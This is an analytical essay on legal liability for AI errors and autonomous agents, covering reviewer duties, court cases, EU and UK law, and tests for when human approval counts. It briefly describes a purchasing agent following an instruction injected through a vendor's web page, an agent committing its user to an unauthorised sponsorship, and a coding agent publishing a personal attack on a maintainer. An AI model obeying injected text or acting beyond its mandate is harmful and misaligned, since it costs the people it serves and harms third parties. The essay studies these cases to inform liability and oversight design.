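Defenders of reviewer liability reply that people check more carefully when they will answer for mistakes. *Mata v. Avianca*, which Yao (2026) discusses in *Acting with AI*, supports their argument. Lawyers in that case filed a brief citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending the opinions after others questioned whether they existed. The lawyers could have discovered the problem by looking up the opinions, and could then have left them out. Holding them responsible gives other lawyers a good reason to look up their citations.

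That reply depends on the reviewer having enough time. If the lender's reviewer needed ten minutes to check each of 300 proposals, a day's work would take 50 hours. The threat of liability cannot give the reviewer more time. The reviewer could refuse every doubtful proposal, resign, or keep approving proposals and hope they are sound.

Information matters just as much. Booth had every reason to want the monitoring to start at once, but the entry screen showed the wrong time. A greater fear of lawsuits might have made her scroll through all 30 orders, but Cerner could have prevented the mistake far more easily by displaying the right time.

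Reviewers also need the power to reject the AI's output, which liability can weaken. Suppose an AI flags ten scans that a radiologist believes are normal, and it is right about one. If the radiologist dismisses all ten flags, they miss a bleed and perhaps face a jury that sides with the patient three times out of four. Ordering more tests for all ten patients carries little legal risk but puts nine healthy people through tests they don't need. For a suspected brain bleed, that may well be the right choice. But if the radiologist does this with every flag, the AI is making the decisions and the review adds nothing. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology studies, likewise argues that disagreeing with the AI has become too risky for radiologists, and that patients face extra tests and anxiety as a result.

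### When review should shift responsibility

A reviewer should become responsible for an AI's error only if a competent person in the same job would probably have caught it. The reviewer needs enough time under the actual workload, access to the facts that would have exposed the error, and freedom to refuse to approve the output without punishment. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* reports a similar proposal by Abràmoff and colleagues, under which clinicians remain liable for assistive AI when they can evaluate its output independently.

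The doctor who ignored a kidney result on the screen meets this test, assuming an ordinary workload, but the doctor misled by the laboratory's mix-up doesn't. Booth's case is harder, because the right information was available but the software had given her a reason not to look for it.

The deployer should have to show that these conditions held, since it sets the workload and keeps the records. It could offer as evidence how often reviewers caught planted errors. Hospitals may object that this reverses the usual burden of proof. But Mello and Guha already advise them to assess how likely people are to catch a tool's errors, given their time with the tool and how much of its working they can see. A hospital that follows this advice should already have most of the evidence.

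Making the reviewer responsible also shouldn't release everyone else from liability. Under the Fourth Circuit's approach to causation, a doctor can be liable for approving an order without reading it, and a developer can be liable for a screen that made this likely. The same reasoning could make a hospital liable for giving the doctor too many orders to read.

A patient would still get nothing if a careful doctor couldn't have caught the error and the patient can't identify a defect in the software, because claims for negligence and product liability would both fail. No-fault compensation would cover these patients without proof that anyone was careless, but developers and hospitals would have less reason to prevent errors unless their contributions rose with the harm their systems caused.

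## Liability when the AI acts without review

The overdose in the malpractice example could also happen without a doctor. A hospital's AI agent reads the record of a patient with poor kidney function, overlooks the kidney result, and orders 100 mg of the drug instead of 50 mg. Nobody reviews the order, and the overdose permanently damages the patient's hearing. There is no reviewer to sue, and the patient can't sue the agent itself, so the possible defendants are the hospital that deployed the agent and the company that developed it. In other settings, a user, such as an investor who tells an agent to trade, could also be a defendant.

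### Contracts that agents make

The law is clearest about contracts. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed their actions. An investor who gives an agent access to an account therefore usually can't cancel a trade just because the agent placed it.

The rebalancing agent that misread 68% as 86% sold $18,000 more in shares than it should have. If share prices rise by 10% before the investor notices, the mistake has cost $1,800. UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, has written a model law on automated contracts that countries can adopt. According to Reed and colleagues, it makes the user responsible unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. Under this rule, the sale stands because the buyer saw an ordinary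 order at the market price.

A user may be bound by a contract their AI makes even if the price is absurd. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a majority of Singapore's highest court upheld crypto trades that computer programs had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault at an exchange. The court looked at what the programmer on the winning side had known and found no intention to exploit anyone's mistake. That test would be harder to apply to a language model, because it doesn't follow fixed rules as those programs did, and nobody decides in advance what prices it will accept.

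These rules protect people who deal with an agent. They do not determine whether the investor can recover the $1,800 from the agent's developer or the broker.

### Moffatt and the deployer

The best-known decision on a deployer's responsibility is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date of their ticket. It linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid full price, and the airline refused a refund. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

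The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving wrong information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal answered that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that customers shouldn't have to check one part of the site against another.

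*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024 BCCRT 149) is weaker authority than its fame suggests. In a message to other legal academics, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The tribunal doesn't discuss how Air Canada built or tested the chatbot, and seems to have inferred carelessness from the wrong answer. The chatbot also only gave advice, and Moffatt bought the tickets. Still, the reasoning should apply more strongly to software that acts, because the patient had nothing to check, whereas Moffatt could have opened the other page.

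By the same reasoning, the hospital can't treat its agent's order as someone else's. But the patient still has to prove that the hospital was careless, for example by never testing whether the agent adjusted doses for kidney function. No settled rule extends an employer's liability for its staff to software. A hospital that tested its agent well may therefore owe the patient nothing for the agent's error, though it would have owed a great deal if a staff pharmacist had made the same error.

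### Mobley and the developer as agent

US discrimination law offers another route to liability, since it may treat the software company itself as the employer's agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. Chang recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* that every application failed, often within minutes and frequently before anyone at the employer had opened his file. In 2023, Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers.

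The federal laws the plaintiff relied on cover employers and their agents. As Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be an agent, because its customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting candidates and advancing others.

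This comes close to basing a developer's liability on whether an employer delegated the decision to the software. If Workday's software had only applied a filter the employer had chosen, such as a required nursing licence, the employer would have made the decision. The theory has the usual weakness that an employer could have someone click through the software's rejections and claim to have decided each one.

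In May 2025, the judge gave preliminary approval for a collective action on behalf of other applicants, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* (2025). By April 2026, the case had thousands of plaintiffs, and Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026) reported a dispute over whether an appeals court should rule immediately on one of the age claims. That claim concerns *disparate impact*, which occurs when a practice disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally.

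On June 22, 2026, the judge also allowed claims under California law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s* that she rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. An agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. She dismissed one plaintiff's new race claim and struck a theory that Workday was liable as an employer in its own right, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

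No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated. Federal agencies are unlikely to bring similar cases soon, since a 2025 executive order cited by Chang (2026) directs them to give disparate-impact claims low priority. And *Mobley* depends on statutes that cover an employer's agents, so it wouldn't help the patient or the investor.

### California bars one excuse

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

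Legislators were mostly acting as a precaution. When California Senate Judiciary Committee staff analysed the bill in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), they knew of no defendant who had won with this defence. They gave *Moffatt* as an example of an attempt, quoting a news report in which Air Canada called its chatbot a separate legal entity. But in the decision, those words are the tribunal's own description of what the airline's argument amounted to.

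AB 316 leaves most disputes as they were. Plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their claims, and the final text expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Two business groups had feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved.

The developer of the dosing agent can't argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen that the agent would skip a kidney result. When nobody can fully predict a system's behaviour, the foreseeability argument may protect the developer about as well as the forbidden one would have. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. Courts needn't go that far, since they usually ask whether the general kind of harm was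 foreseeable, and a wrong dose is the most obvious risk of software that orders drugs.

### Defects and the new EU directive

Even if a US court treats the dosing agent as a product, the patient's chances against the developer depend on the type of defect. A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the product's intended design, and the maker is liable for it even if the maker took all possible care. For a *design defect*, many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which for a language model could mean a long and expensive dispute between experts.

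Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. If the dosing agent's training records had left out kidney results, the patient could then win without proposing a better model. This shortcut is attractive, but manufacturing defects usually affect only a few units, such as one kettle in a thousand with a cracked handle. Every copy of the agent would have the same flaw, which is normally a sign of bad design.

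The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive's preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand is also treated as a manufacturer. A deployer can therefore take on a manufacturer's liability by putting its name on someone else's agent.

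Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes two new kinds of help for claimants: access to the manufacturer's evidence, and presumptions of defect or causation that the manufacturer can rebut. One presumption is available when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the logs show that the agent retrieved the kidney result and ordered the full dose anyway, a court might presume a defect, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. Januschewsky (2026) points out in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the manufacturer can also be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update while it still controls the software.

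The directive covers physical injury, psychological harm, property damage, and the destruction of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it excludes the investor's $1,800 even if the trading agent was defective.

### Twenty-seven national laws

The new rules apply to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. The original text excluded products that arrived that day, but a correction included them, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date, and many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft legislation, seven at an earlier stage, and five with no known progress, including Spain and Portugal.

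Several countries have since moved to update their product liability laws. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Sweden's government proposed one on October 15, according to Regeringskansliet's *Stärkt skydd för den som drabbas av skador från bristfälliga produkter* (2026). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on December 4, Januschewsky reports.

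Delay in writing an EU directive into national law matters because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. A patient in Madrid may have to rely on older Spanish law, though courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

Patients may also get different results in countries that meet the deadline. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at release. Finland excludes this defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering. An AI developer can credibly argue that some of its model's failures were undiscoverable before release, so the same overdose might lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

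The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 and later dropped them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that EU lawmakers are now split over reviving them. A Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison is a fair reply to people who oppose liability altogether, but the new directive already covers injuries from both chargers and AI. The larger gaps are in its coverage of financial loss and of deployers who don't count as manufacturers.

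### Cars that drive themselves

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance who is responsible for how a self-driving car drives. The government can authorise a car as self-driving if it is safe enough compared with careful and competent human drivers. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, then takes responsibility for the car's driving. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is generally not guilty of an offence for how the car drives. If the car runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company, order it to make changes, or suspend the car's authorisation.

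The person still has to take over if the car signals them to and gives them enough time, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. Their legal protection is against prosecution and has little to do with compensation. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer pay people who are injured when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, including the person in the driving seat. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

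This arrangement helps victims because they don't have to prove a software defect. The insurer and the manufacturer, who can both afford experts, can argue about that later. But the arrangement is largely untested because the government planned to bring the 2024 Act fully into force only in the second half of 2027.

This scheme would also be hard to copy for general-purpose agents. Reed and colleagues observe that testing and certification schemes like this one are specific to a single activity. Cars also already had registration and compulsory insurance. An agent that both orders drugs and books flights has neither, and no regulator could test it against a competent human at every job a user might give it.

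### The eye test whose maker accepts liability

The company now called Digital Diagnostics, which developed the eye test IDx-DR, voluntarily accepted liability for the software's diagnoses and took out malpractice insurance. Its founder, the eye doctor Michael Abràmoff, has argued that makers of autonomous AI should do this because the primary care doctors who use the test generally aren't trained to read retinal photographs.

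The American Medical Association adopted a similar position in 2019. Its policy holds that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and that they must accept it and carry suitable insurance. The policy also puts liability on anyone who requires doctors to use an AI system and so prevents them from reducing its risks. The argument is good when the doctor cannot check the result, although the AMA represents doctors, who benefit from the policy.

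A company can accept liability without having to pay for every mistake. The FDA authorised IDx-DR knowing that it would miss some cases, so a patient whose disease it missed might struggle to prove negligence or a defect. The company's promise mainly ensures that patients know whom to sue and that there is insurance.

A developer can also make such a promise more easily about a narrow product. Digital Diagnostics can estimate how often its software will miss one disease in photographs from one camera, and an insurer can set a premium based on that estimate. The developer of a general-purpose agent doesn't know in advance what customers will ask the agent to do, so its error rate is harder to estimate.

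### Proposals for a general rule

Under *strict liability*, the developer would pay for harm without proof that it was careless or, in stronger versions, that the AI was defective. David Vladeck's *Machines Without Principals* (2014) proposed a version for driverless-car crashes that nobody can explain. Renee Henson (2024) would treat AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives. Negligence law requires only reasonable care, whereas a developer that pays for all the harm has a reason to keep making its agent safer and to keep it out of jobs it does badly.

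The main objection to strict liability is that it could discourage the use of agents that are safer than people. Suppose a dosing agent causes two serious overdoses in 10,000 orders, human prescribers cause five, and each overdose does $500,000 of harm. The agent's developer would have to pay an average of $100 per order. If patients can prove negligence in only one of the five human cases, the hospital would pay an average of $50 per order in compensation for human prescribing. The hospital could then save money by using human prescribers, even though they cause more overdoses.

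In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Ryan Abbott proposes judging software under a negligence standard if its maker can show that it is safer than a reasonable person. As such software becomes common, the standard of care would rise to what comparable software achieves, and would eventually apply to people as well. The dosing agent's error would then be negligent if competing agents would have noticed the kidney result. This approach rewards developers for making software safer than people, but some injured patients would get no compensation, and a new type of agent may have no competitors for comparison.

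*Employer-style liability* would fall on the deployer. Mihailis Diamantis argues in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that a corporation should answer for algorithms it substantially controls and benefits from, much as it does for its staff. Deployers would then have reason to restrict an agent's permissions, test it, and insist that developers share the cost of errors. Software has no duty of care, but a court could ask whether the act would have been negligent if a person had done it. Ordering the full dose with the kidney result on record clearly would have been negligent. The test makes much less sense for work no person could do, such as adjusting thousands of portfolios every second.

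*Compulsory insurance* ensures that someone can pay, but it doesn't decide who is liable, so its supporters usually combine it with a rule that does. In 2020, the European Parliament called for strict liability and mandatory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation for death or injury capped at €2 million. Insurers could reward good controls with lower premiums, but they need records of past losses to set those premiums, and a model may change before they have any. AI failures can also happen simultaneously, unlike most car crashes. A bad update could cause the same overdose in fifty hospitals on the same night.

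Herbosch doubts that AI agents need a new liability regime, arguing that they mostly resemble traditional products. On this view, the real difficulties arise with very complex systems and with systems that mostly benefit people other than those who would pay for the harm. Herbosch also distinguishes people who choose to rely on an agent from people who don't, such as a patient who doesn't know the hospital uses one.

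That last distinction seems more useful than a single rule for every agent. The investor chose the trading agent and gave it instructions, but the patient did neither. In the patient's case, holding the hospital liable as if it were the AI's employer looks like the best of these proposals, provided the hospital can recover from the developer when the model was at fault. The patient knows which hospital gave the treatment, and the hospital is much better able to investigate the software. A small clinic might lack the bargaining power to get that right of recovery by contract, so the law would need to provide it.

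### How far waivers work

Many companies rely on their terms to limit their liability, as Robinhood does when it makes customers assume all the risk of an agent's trades. A waiver binds only people who agreed to it, so a developer's terms can't stop a patient who never accepted them from suing.

Even signed waivers often fail when the harm is physical. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had made a patient sign on admission. In the UK, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury that its negligence causes. The new EU directive also bars manufacturers from using contract terms to avoid liability to victims, as ActuIA points out.

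Courts are much more willing to let people sign away claims for financial loss, and they rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial loss in the first place. But US securities law voids terms in which customers give up its protections, such as an adviser's fiduciary duty. *Moffatt* doesn't help much here, because Air Canada never produced the contract terms it tried to rely on, and the tribunal didn't have to decide whether they would have protected the airline.

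Banks face a similar dispute. On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). ActuIA reports that the bank also warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details.

That warning may have some support in statute. US law limits what consumers lose to unauthorised electronic transfers, often to $50 if they report the problem quickly. Consumers can't waive this protection, but it generally doesn't cover transfers by a person to whom they gave the means of access, such as a cousin who borrowed their bank card. Courts would have to decide whether this exception also applies to an AI agent, which isn't a person.

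### One overdose and one trade under each rule

Suppose the broker supplied the trading agent in its own app, under terms that put all losses on the investor. The table applies each rule to the hearing damage and to the $1,800 loss.

| Rule | Who pays for the overdose | Who pays for the excess sale |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The hospital or developer, if the patient proves it was careless | Usually the investor |
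| Negligence with AB 316 | The same, but neither can blame the agent's autonomy | Usually the investor |
| EU product liability | The developer, if the agent was defective | The investor |
| Strict developer liability | The developer | The developer, if the rule covers financial loss |
| Raised standard of care | The developer, if comparable agents would have halved the dose | The developer, if comparable agents would have read 68% correctly and the rule covers financial loss |
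| Employer-style liability | The hospital | The broker, unless its terms hold |
| Insurer pays first, as for UK cars | An insurer, which may recover from the developer | An insurer, if the scheme covers financial loss |
| Developer accepts liability, as for IDx-DR | The developer's insurer, if the patient proves a claim | The developer, if it makes the same promise about money |

Now suppose the laboratory had mixed up two samples, so that the record showed healthy kidneys and a careful pharmacist would also have ordered 100 mg. The hospital would no longer be liable under the employer-style rule, and the patient would probably fail to prove a defect in the agent. Under the strongest form of strict liability, the developer would still have to pay for the laboratory's mistake and then try to recover the money. The patient doesn't need that rule to be compensated, because the patient can sue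 the laboratory for its negligence.

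## Which test could divide reviewed outputs from autonomous actions

If a pharmacist had clicked "approve" on the dosing agent's order without reading it, the patient would have been no safer, but the hospital could have called the overdose a human decision. Whether a court should accept that depends on how the law separates reviewed outputs from autonomous actions. Lawmakers have at least five tests to choose from. Each one treats an output as advice on a different condition:

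- *Basis*: the reviewer could check the grounds for the output in the time available.
- *Approval*: a person had to approve that particular action.
- *Mandate*: the system did not choose what to do within limits that someone set beforehand.
- *Reliance*: the person made a real decision instead of just following the output.
- *Effect*: a mistake would be minor and easy to undo.

US device law applies a basis test to decision support, while financial law relies mostly on approval and mandate tests. The best-known version of the reliance test comes from EU data protection law, though the test also resembles the doctrine of de facto control over a brokerage account.

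### SCHUFA and the lender who follows the score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to lenders. One lender turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. A bank employee had made the final decision to refuse her, according to *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*.

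In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score could itself be the decision. It found that all three conditions of Article 22 of the GDPR could be met before the bank did anything. "Decision" was broad enough to include calculating a score, the calculation was automated, and the score significantly affected OQ, the loan applicant. On the last condition, the court relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

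This reasoning let the court avoid judging how carefully the bank employee had worked. The court also worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, and the bank could not have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The ruling doesn't ban credit scores. An automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract, if legislation with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person normally also has the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the result.

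The court did not define "strongly." German trial courts seem to read the term broadly, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. In March 2025, the Bamberg Regional Court inferred from bank letters and the score's commercial use that the score played a determining role, while accepting that it need not be the only reason for a refusal. That September, Austria's data protection authority barred another agency, KSV1870, from scoring a complainant for automated decisions without their consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

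Commentators disagree about whether a capable reviewer takes a case outside Article 22. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a decision can be automated even when the responsible person has both formal and substantive power to decide. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a German lawyer's guide, says the prohibition doesn't apply if a competent person actually reviews the result and can change it. Helbing's narrower reading seems better as a general rule, because the broader one would give a firm little reason to improve its reviews.

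*Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) collects several decisions about nominal reviewers that fit the narrower reading. Uber's fraud software flagged drivers, and staff in Kraków supposedly reviewed the cases before Uber closed the accounts. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated the terminations of four drivers as automated because Uber couldn't show what its staff had done. Portugal's data protection authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2021 about software that scored how likely students were to have cheated. Professors had the final say but no guidance on interpreting the scores, so they would probably confirm most of them. By contrast, Spain's authority accepted that employees of the bank Caixabank exercised their own judgement when they used customer profiles to set credit and prices.

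The UK's version of the rule now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" and permits most such decisions by default, with safeguards. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports criticism that this encourages firms to add token reviewers.

Much of the later litigation has concerned explanations. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment (Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025)). The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to understand which data the assessment used and how, though Helbing notes that providing a complex formula would not be enough. In November 2025, a court in Wiesbaden found that SCHUFA had failed to explain how it arrived at one consumer's score of 85.96% (PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores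 hurt consumers*).

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions about people, so it would not apply to most software updates or orders for factory supplies. Because it protects people from systems that others impose on them, an investor who loses money through a trading agent they chose probably can't rely on it either.

### Four agents under five tests

The tests give different answers for quite ordinary agents. Consider these four:

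- A *coding agent* repairs the checkout of an online shop and asks an engineer to approve a 600-line change before deploying it to the live site. The engineer has five minutes and has accepted the last hundred changes.
- A *purchasing agent*, an example from Darapaneni and colleagues, compares quotes and reorders factory supplies without asking, up to 50,000 rupees per order.
- An *email agent* drafts replies to a small firm's customers. The owner reads each draft, rewrites about a third of them, and presses send.
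- A *migration agent* moves a firm's customer records to a new billing system in 40 steps. The owner approves a one-page plan at the start. Two of the steps are deleting the old records and sending invoices to 5,000 customers.

| Test | Coding agent | Purchasing agent | Email agent | Migration agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Executing, because five minutes is too short for 600 lines | Executing, because nobody checks before the order | Advising | Mixed, because the owner can check the plan but not what the agent meets along the way |
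| Approval | Advising | Executing | Advising | Executing, because the owner approved no individual step |
| Mandate | Advising, because the engineer decides on release | Executing | Advising | Mixed, because the plan fixes most steps but not how to merge conflicting records |
| Reliance | Probably executing | Executing | Advising | Unclear, because one approval shows no habit |
| Effect | Serious, because lost sales stay lost | Minor for each order, larger in total | Usually minor, but nobody can unsend a promise | Serious for two steps, minor for most |

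The effect test misses the danger of the purchasing agent if a regulator applies it to one order at a time. The agent seems easy to classify because nobody reviews its orders beforehand. In the example, a vendor's web page contains text telling the reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows this instruction and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. If every order were at the agent's spending limit, the factory would overpay by about 8,300 rupees per order and 333,000 rupees in total, even though each order would be within the agent's mandate.

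The approval test misclassifies the coding agent because the engineer can stop the release but has no realistic way of knowing whether to. The reliance test classifies this case better, although Helbing treats a high acceptance rate as an indication of automated decision-making, not conclusive proof.

The email agent is the best example of real review, but its mistakes can be harder to reverse than a faulty software release. An action's effect is therefore a poor way to determine who made the decision, though it is much more useful for determining how much checking the decision needs.

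### How a firm could game each test

A firm can pass the approval test by bundling fifty actions behind one click. The basis test is harder to pass, but if it depends on the developer's intent, the developer can pass it by recommending ten minutes of review in the manual, even if the deployer gives staff only thirty seconds. The developer can also supply a long, fluent explanation that few people will read.

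A firm could get around the mandate test by having the agent write the mandate. Suppose a trading agent drafts twenty exact conditions for buying and selling, and the customer accepts them all with one tap. Formally, the customer has chosen every condition, and the software only carries them out.

The reliance test has already produced a workaround. Helbing reports that credit agencies protect themselves with contracts that forbid customers to rely on a score alone or to a "determining" degree. Such a clause might make some lenders more careful, but it isn't evidence that any of them are. A deployer could also tell reviewers to reject one proposal in ten at random. Its records would then show a healthy-looking acceptance rate of 90%, even though the reviewers had exercised no judgement. Planting errors among the proposals would expose this, since random rejection would stop only about a tenth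 of the planted errors.

An agent can avoid a fixed threshold in an effect test by splitting one action into several smaller ones. A purchasing agent limited to 50,000 rupees per order can place four orders instead of one for 200,000. Mike argues that EU law should add up small automated steps when their combined effect on a person is significant, and cites fines that the ride-hailing company Ola automatically imposed on its drivers. A Dutch court held that the fines fell under Article 22. But the same court did not extend the article to Uber's allocation of individual rides, so the case law only partly supports this reading. Adding up the steps is still the right way to handle deliberate splitting, and it would also have caught the forty bad orders.

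### Levels of autonomy and authority

Several published proposals replace the single line with a scale. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief, has five levels and draws on UK law for self-driving cars. The user of a narrow, closely supervised agent would bear most of the liability, and more would shift to developers as the user's control decreased. Strict liability might apply to Level 5 agents, which have open-ended access and little oversight, but not to Level 4 agents with enough built-in checks, such as approval of plans and sign-off for transactions.

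Interface expects this to encourage developers to build better controls. It could equally encourage them to add ineffective approval buttons, unless someone tests whether the buttons work. Interface also recognises that users might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if they thought the developer would pay for all the damage, so it would leave both with some responsibility.

A scale still needs dividing lines. In the brief's summary, responsibility starts to shift towards developers at level 3, but the main text groups level 3 with the levels at which the user is in charge. A court deciding who pays for an accident with a level 3 agent would have to choose between these two positions.

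Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, use separate scales for autonomy and for what IMDA calls the action-space. They adapt the autonomy scale from the five user roles that run from operator to observer. Their other scale, which they call agency, has five levels:

1. It works only with text that someone gives it.
2. It uses safe local tools.
3. It reads outside sources but can't change them.
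4. It makes changes that are cheap to reverse, such as a draft or a pending record.
5. It makes changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment or a final submission.

An agent that scans new legislation all night and posts summaries to an internal dashboard is highly autonomous, but it only advises. A tool that sends a formal legal notice whenever an official tells it to has almost no autonomy, yet it can do lasting damage. Safin and Balta also point out that approval doesn't make an action more reversible.

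Han sets out four levels of authority for AI agents in finance, from assisting to acting autonomously, and firms should keep more evidence as an agent's authority increases. A credit agent that summarises an applicant's file leaves the decision to a loan officer, while one that refuses the loan must leave enough records for an auditor to reconstruct the refusal. Han would also require new authorisation whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the retained evidence changes materially. That seems sensible for long-running tasks, because an owner who approves a plan doesn't necessarily approve a different model carrying it out days later.

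EU law has no separate category for AI agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the obligations that apply to an agent depend on the field it is used in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk under the AI Act, while a coding agent with much the same architecture may be subject mainly to transparency duties.

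### Confirmation for actions that matter

Another approach is to let an agent do routine work but require confirmation before actions that are irreversible, costly or likely to affect other people. Safin and Balta distinguish fixed checkpoints, which always stop the agent at a given step, from escalation, in which the agent determines when it needs help. Escalation saves the reviewer's time, but it would not have stopped the purchasing agent, which detected no problem with its orders.

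One incident Yao describes shows why effects on other people belong on the list. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. A limit on payments would not have helped, because the harm came from the agent's promise to pay.

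In the other incident, a coding agent reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had allowed it to blog and did not review the post. The attack cost nothing to publish, and the maintainer it harmed had never agreed to deal with the agent.

Nearly every email affects someone else, though, so a rule that covered all effects on third parties would require confirmation for almost everything. The rule should probably cover only significant effects, such as making a commitment, accusing someone, disclosing private information or changing someone's access to money or work.

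### When an approval step pays

Suppose a proportion *p* of an agent's actions are wrong, a reviewer catches a share *d* of those errors, each catch avoids a loss of *L*, and each review costs *c*. An approval step pays for itself when:

p × d × L > c

Suppose 0.5% of actions are wrong, the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each error costs $2,000. Reviewing an action then avoids an average loss of 0.5% × 60% × $2,000 = $6. If the review costs $2, the firm gains an average of $4 per action.

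If the reviewer catches only 20% of the errors, review saves $2 on average, which equals its cost. If the reviewer catches 5%, roughly the rate at which testers refused a dangerous command after many earlier requests, the firm would spend $2 to save an average of 50 cents.

The formula leaves out sound actions that the reviewer wrongly rejects. If the reviewer rejects 1% of them and each rejection costs $100 in delay, the gain falls by about another $1 per action. *d* is also not fixed, because requiring approval for trivial actions can tire the reviewer and make the approval steps that matter less valuable.

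Whether a firm keeps the approval step also depends on whose losses it counts. If customers bear $1,900 of each $2,000 loss, the step saves the firm only 30 cents per action. A firm that considers only its own costs would drop the step, even though it saves the firm and its customers a combined $6 per action. Making the firm liable for the whole loss could correct this, as could a rule requiring the review.

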